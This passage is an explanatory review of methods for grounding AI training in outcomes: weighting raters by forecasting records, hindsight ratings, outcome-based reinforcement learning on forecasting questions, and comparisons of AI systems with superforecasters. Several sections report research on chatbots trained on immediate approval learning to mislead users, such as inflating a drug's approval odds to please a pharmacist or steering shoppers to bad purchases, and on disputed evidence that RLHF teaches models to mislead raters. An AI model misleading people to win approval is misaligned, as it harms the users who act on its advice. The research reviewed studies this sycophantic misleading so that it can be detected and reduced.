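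This shows that people with accurate short-run forecasts and people with inaccurate ones held similar views about the long run, so weighting people by their short-run scores would barely change the group's estimates. Nobody can know yet whether the more accurate group is also better at long-run forecasting. The study could also have missed a weak link between short-run accuracy and long-run views, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck.

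These records call for caution for two other reasons. First, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone can therefore score well in the short run by habitually expecting little to happen, which does little to qualify them to judge whether a catastrophe will occur in the next 75 years. Second, overall scores can hide differences between topics. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but on four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. This difference is still weak evidence because rapid progress in AI drove all four results.

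When the next group of questions resolves in 2030, researchers will be able to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight. Until then, an organiser has better grounds for using a rater's six-month record to predict their accuracy over a year than over several decades.

### Whether a good record should give taste more influence

Waiting longer won't produce an outcome to check a preference against, but there is still a case for giving good forecasters more say. Many apparent preferences contain predictions, and a good forecasting record is evidence that those predictions are reliable. The record may also be a sign of care, since someone who reads the trial data before forecasting probably reads both answers before choosing between them.

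The argument against relying on a rater's record is that it is not evidence about taste. For example, a record of forecasting drug approvals cannot show whose preferences should count for more.

Good forecasters are also unlikely to be typical of the people who will use the system. Suppose 20 of 100 raters have excellent records, and 80% of them prefer long, technical answers. Of the other 80, 60% prefer short ones. With equal weights, short answers get 52% of the vote. If the 20 good forecasters count three times as much as the others, short answers get 43%, and the reward model learns to favour long ones. The organiser has then let a minority overrule the majority on a matter of taste because the minority knew more about the FDA. If the people who lose influence have less education or less time, the system will also serve users like them less well.

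The organiser can use repeated pairs to find careless raters, exclude them, and count everyone else equally. This answers a possible argument for weighting, which is that equal weights are a choice too and let careless raters dilute the views of careful ones.

Raters' records can still improve the predictive part of a verdict. In the earlier example, two raters shared values that favoured Answer A only if the chance of approval was above 62.5%. They chose different answers because one put the chance at 70% and the other at 55%. If the raters with the best records put it at 50%, the organiser can show both raters that forecast and ask them again. By their own values, both should now prefer Answer B. This lets the best forecasters influence what the raters expect, while each rater's values still count equally.

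### Research proposals with only experts to judge them

Prediction is harder to separate from taste when a judgement thoroughly mixes the two, as judgements of research ideas do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No outcome was available, so the test uses experts' opinions as the ground truth.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After the discussions, agreement was 49% overall, but 68% among judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence.

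The final test keeps only pairs that one strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart, and it uses that researcher's preference as the label. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including one who supplied 38, and four supplied none. An AI model that scores well has therefore learned to predict mainly the preferences of three researchers.

The 77% accuracy that Baig and colleagues estimate for human experts measures agreement between experts. For each proposal in a pair, they drew a score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the one who supplied the label. They then counted how often the proposal with the higher score matched the label, leaving out ties. The experts came from two organisations in the same field and may share assumptions that later research will overturn. The instructions also encouraged consensus by asking for preferences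 that an experienced researcher in the area would agree with.

The recorded discussions give some idea of how much a track record could help. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
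| One researcher did not know earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Different expectations about research can be checked, at least if someone carries it out. An organiser could ask researchers to predict the result of each proposed experiment, run a random sample, and score the predictions. *rTaste* (2026) does something similar with AI agents, which propose inexpensive experiments and predict the results. It also notes that opinions of a research idea can change once someone has tried it. A record of good predictions would be a reason to trust a researcher's expectations about other experiments of the same kind.

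A rater's record would not settle how much novelty is worth compared with feasibility. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) offers a more cautious way to report results on that question. It compares AI models' choices of research direction with the directions that human authors proposed, but does not treat the authors' choices as correct. It separates models that consistently choose differently from the authors from models whose choices keep changing. An organiser could describe human raters in the same way, and keep lasting differences between them in the data instead of letting the most confident rater decide.

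## Bringing later outcomes into the training of the model

Scoring raters improves a model only indirectly, by changing how much weight each rater's labels get. Developers can also use outcomes directly in training. They can ask people to rate an answer after seeing its results, or they can skip the raters and reward the model for forecasts that come true.

### Why immediate ratings reward false hopes

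A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation hasn't acted on it yet, so the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the advice shapes those expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings therefore reward a model for making users too optimistic.

Suppose the FDA has a 40% chance of approving the new drug in time. Signing the contract for the older medicine is worth 2 points to the pharmacist whatever the FDA does. Waiting is worth 10 points if the FDA approves the drug in time and −10 if it does not. An honest answer gives the chance of approval as 40%, and another answer gives it as 90%.

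| Answer | Pharmacist's choice | Value the pharmacist expects | Average value after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40%" | Signs | 2 | 2 |
| "90%" | Waits | 8 | −2 |

If ratings follow these values, the exaggeration scores 6 points higher than the honest answer when rated immediately, but the honest answer scores 4 points higher on average when rated after the FDA's decision. A single late rating can still mislead, because the honest answer looks bad in the 40% of cases where the FDA approves the drug.

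Collecting real ratings months later is slow, and letting people follow bad advice to study the results is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, a second language model predicts what happens next, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing the predicted outcome. The second model must not read the conversation, because the chatbot's misleading claims could bias its prediction.

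Liang and colleagues say some inaccuracy in the simulator is acceptable because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors. But the simulator still has to be accurate enough to rank the user's options correctly. If the simulated chance of approval is 50%, waiting is worth 0 on average and the honest answer still earns more reward. If the simulated chance is 70%, waiting is worth 4, and training rewards the chatbot for anything that persuades the pharmacist to wait, including the false 90%.

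The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. If users value each month's consequences at 90% of the previous month's, everything after the first year carries about 28% of the total weight. A simulation that stops after a year would miss any harm that appears only later.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues mainly tested the method on a shopping task. A chatbot helped a user choose among three products, such as televisions, using a table of prices and features that only the chatbot could see. A user who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 got 0.67.

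A large language model gave the training feedback in place of people. When a small chatbot was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, its simulated users got an average utility of −0.71, even though most of them gave it the top rating. When the feedback took simulated outcomes into account, the average utility was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately.

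The researchers then ran a user study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose questions from a short menu to ask one of two chatbots, whose replies the researchers had generated in advance. Participants rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Participants then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

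| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The differences are large, but the task was artificial. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the television, and the researchers set the requirement. A television's specifications show whether it has 8K resolution, so that outcome is much easier to simulate than an FDA decision or a medicine shortage. The 200 people also shared only ten scenarios, so significance tests that treat their responses as independent probably overstate how certain the result is.

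People who bought nothing received no new information. A chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would therefore not get a bad rating in hindsight, just as a lender never finds out that a refused borrower would have repaid.

### Does ordinary RLHF teach models to mislead?

The case for hindsight would be stronger if ordinary training on human approval were known to produce misleading models, but the evidence for this is disputed. Wen and colleagues reported that raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and reran part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They think errors in the setup caused much of the effect.

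The question-answering task used stories of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but none of the story. The language model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answer, so training could reward little except a plausible argument. In the rerun, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

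Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or how the researchers prompted it.

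Wen and colleagues replied that the information was intentionally limited, because human evaluators often have to work with limited information too. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that imitates hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question.

The reanalysis is also incomplete, since it reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The raters in that study had the whole passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained, so the finding holds for those models. It is still unknown how often a sound training process would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people, and say this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback.

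The shopping experiment avoids the main flaw because its chatbot could always see the facts it needed to be honest.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for matching the answer key instead of for predicted human approval. Correctness improved, and the model's remaining errors misled raters far less often. Only some tasks have an answer key, but later events can provide one for forecasts.

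### Training on past events without leaking the answer

Training on outcomes needs no rater and no reward model. The language model gives a probability for an event, and once the outcome is known, a proper scoring rule scores that probability to produce the reward. To avoid waiting months for each reward, researchers mostly use past events and hide from the model everything published after a chosen date.

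Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date on which it was open and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes.

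Every forecast on the 1,265 test questions was dated after the last outcome in the training set. The researchers kept only questions whose original closing date had passed, to avoid a bias towards events that resolve early. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to find and exclude questions whose headlines revealed later information.

The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed. The training method generates several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A common version, called GRPO, also divides each forecast's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group. This division can undo the benefit of using a proper score.

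Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model generates two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores 0.005 better than the average of the two. If it does not, the 100% forecast scores 0.095 worse. Its average advantage is

0.9 × 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.095 = −0.005

so training favours the correct 90%. Dividing by the spread turns both differences into 1, and the average advantage of the 100% forecast becomes

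0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

Training with this division favours overconfident forecasts. In the experiment, 39.3% of forecasts from the model trained this way were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, compared with 7.9% without the division.

Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese or contain gibberish, because the Brier score covers only the final number. The researchers added penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations. Their best model used ReMax, another method without the division, and was trained on about 100,000 additional computer-generated questions.

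| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Best trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Training improved both measures, but combining seven forecasts probably helped too, and the market price was still much more accurate than any model.

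### Questions from the news

Few topics have a prediction market with thousands of questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generate questions from news articles instead. They choose a cutoff date, then have an AI system write a question and the model in training forecast the answer, both using only articles from before that date. A separate model reads later articles and records the outcome without seeing the forecast, so its mistakes add noise but the model in training cannot influence them.

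The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions, using the logarithmic score as the reward. Like Metaculus, they limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. All the events resolved after the original model's knowledge cutoff. The table shows results for 293 human-written Metaculus questions and 500 generated questions.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
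|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| After training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Untrained model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The improvement is large, partly because the original model was hardly better than answering 50% every time. Much of its error was miscalibration, which adds at least the square of the calibration error to the Brier score, or about 0.047 (0.218²) on the Metaculus questions. A recalibration curve might therefore have achieved about two-thirds of the 0.068 gain without any retraining. *Future-as-Label* compares the trained model with larger models and with combined forecasts, but not with a recalibrated version of the original. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Lightning Rod Labs, which makes the system that generated the questions, so independent tests would be valuable.

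Hidden-date questions also become outdated. A question about last June's FDA decision can help train a model whose data ended in January, but a newer model's data may already include the answer.

### Training on events that have not happened yet

Using real future events removes the risk that the training data contain the answers. Each evening, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and forecasts the answers, and the system stores the forecasts and search steps. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates Brier scores and updates the model.

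After eight days of this training, three small models had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. They improved in most subject areas, and also on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes/no questions.

On average, the system found no answer for 36% of the questions at the scheduled time and discarded them, even though some answers would have appeared later. Discarding them wastes forecasts and could distort the training if sources publish one type of outcome sooner than the other. The models were also able to search prediction markets, so they may have learned partly to copy market prices.

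The daily cycle works because the events resolve quickly. It allows about 150 rounds of training in five months. A January forecast about the drug produces a single reward in the summer, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that made the forecast.

### How models compare with human forecasters

The best AI systems have nearly caught up with skilled human forecasters. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best model had 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 in spring 2026, or about a year of progress.

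The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time.

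Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable, since teamwork and updating are central to how superforecasters normally work. The company also suspects that some systems just copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten those prices by August 2026. A high rank on market questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the price.

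*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a more recent comparison with humans, from a Metaculus tournament. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems lost by 12 points, so an organiser has to choose the system carefully.

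Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close, and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August.

These comparisons do not show how much training on outcomes contributed. Cassi's system, for example, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, and those steps may have contributed more to its success than the training did.

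An organiser can no longer assume that a person will forecast the FDA's decision better than an AI system. Raters may also use AI systems without saying so. The organiser can address both problems by recording an AI forecast first and paying raters only for improving on it. Suppose the AI system gives approval a 60% chance, but a rater who has read the trial data correctly believes the chance is 80%. Reporting 80% improves the expected Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04, while copying the AI forecast leaves the score unchanged.

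### When to use outcomes and when to ask people

Training directly on outcomes makes the most sense when thousands of them arrive quickly and are easy to check. *Future-as-Label* used about 5,000 questions, and eight days of *FutureWorld* would produce roughly 2,600 usable ones. The FDA approves only about 50 entirely new drugs a year, so collecting 5,000 decisions on such drugs would take most of a century.

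A few hundred outcomes are better used to test a model than to train it. The organiser can use them to check whether a model trained on other events also forecasts drug approvals well, and to score raters or recalibrate forecasts.

Training on outcomes also does not ensure that a model's answers reflect what it has learned. A model could correctly estimate the drug's chances at 40% and still give the pharmacist a figure of 90% if another part of its training rewards pleasing answers. Ratings given in hindsight address that problem, so a developer may need both methods.

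People are still useful for choosing the questions. Automated systems tend to select questions that public data can settle, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas. A hospital pharmacist might point out that a drug's approval date matters less than the date of its first delivery, which no public database records. For much the same reason, Good Judgment gets its topics from people who have decisions to make.

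Human judgement also matters where outcomes are rare or late, such as the safety of a new type of drug over twenty years. Somebody also has to check the explanation behind a forecast, because scoring only the probability does not reward clear or truthful reasoning.

Preferences have to come from people too. An AI system can estimate the probability that the FDA will approve the drug in time, but only the people affected can say how much each result matters to them.
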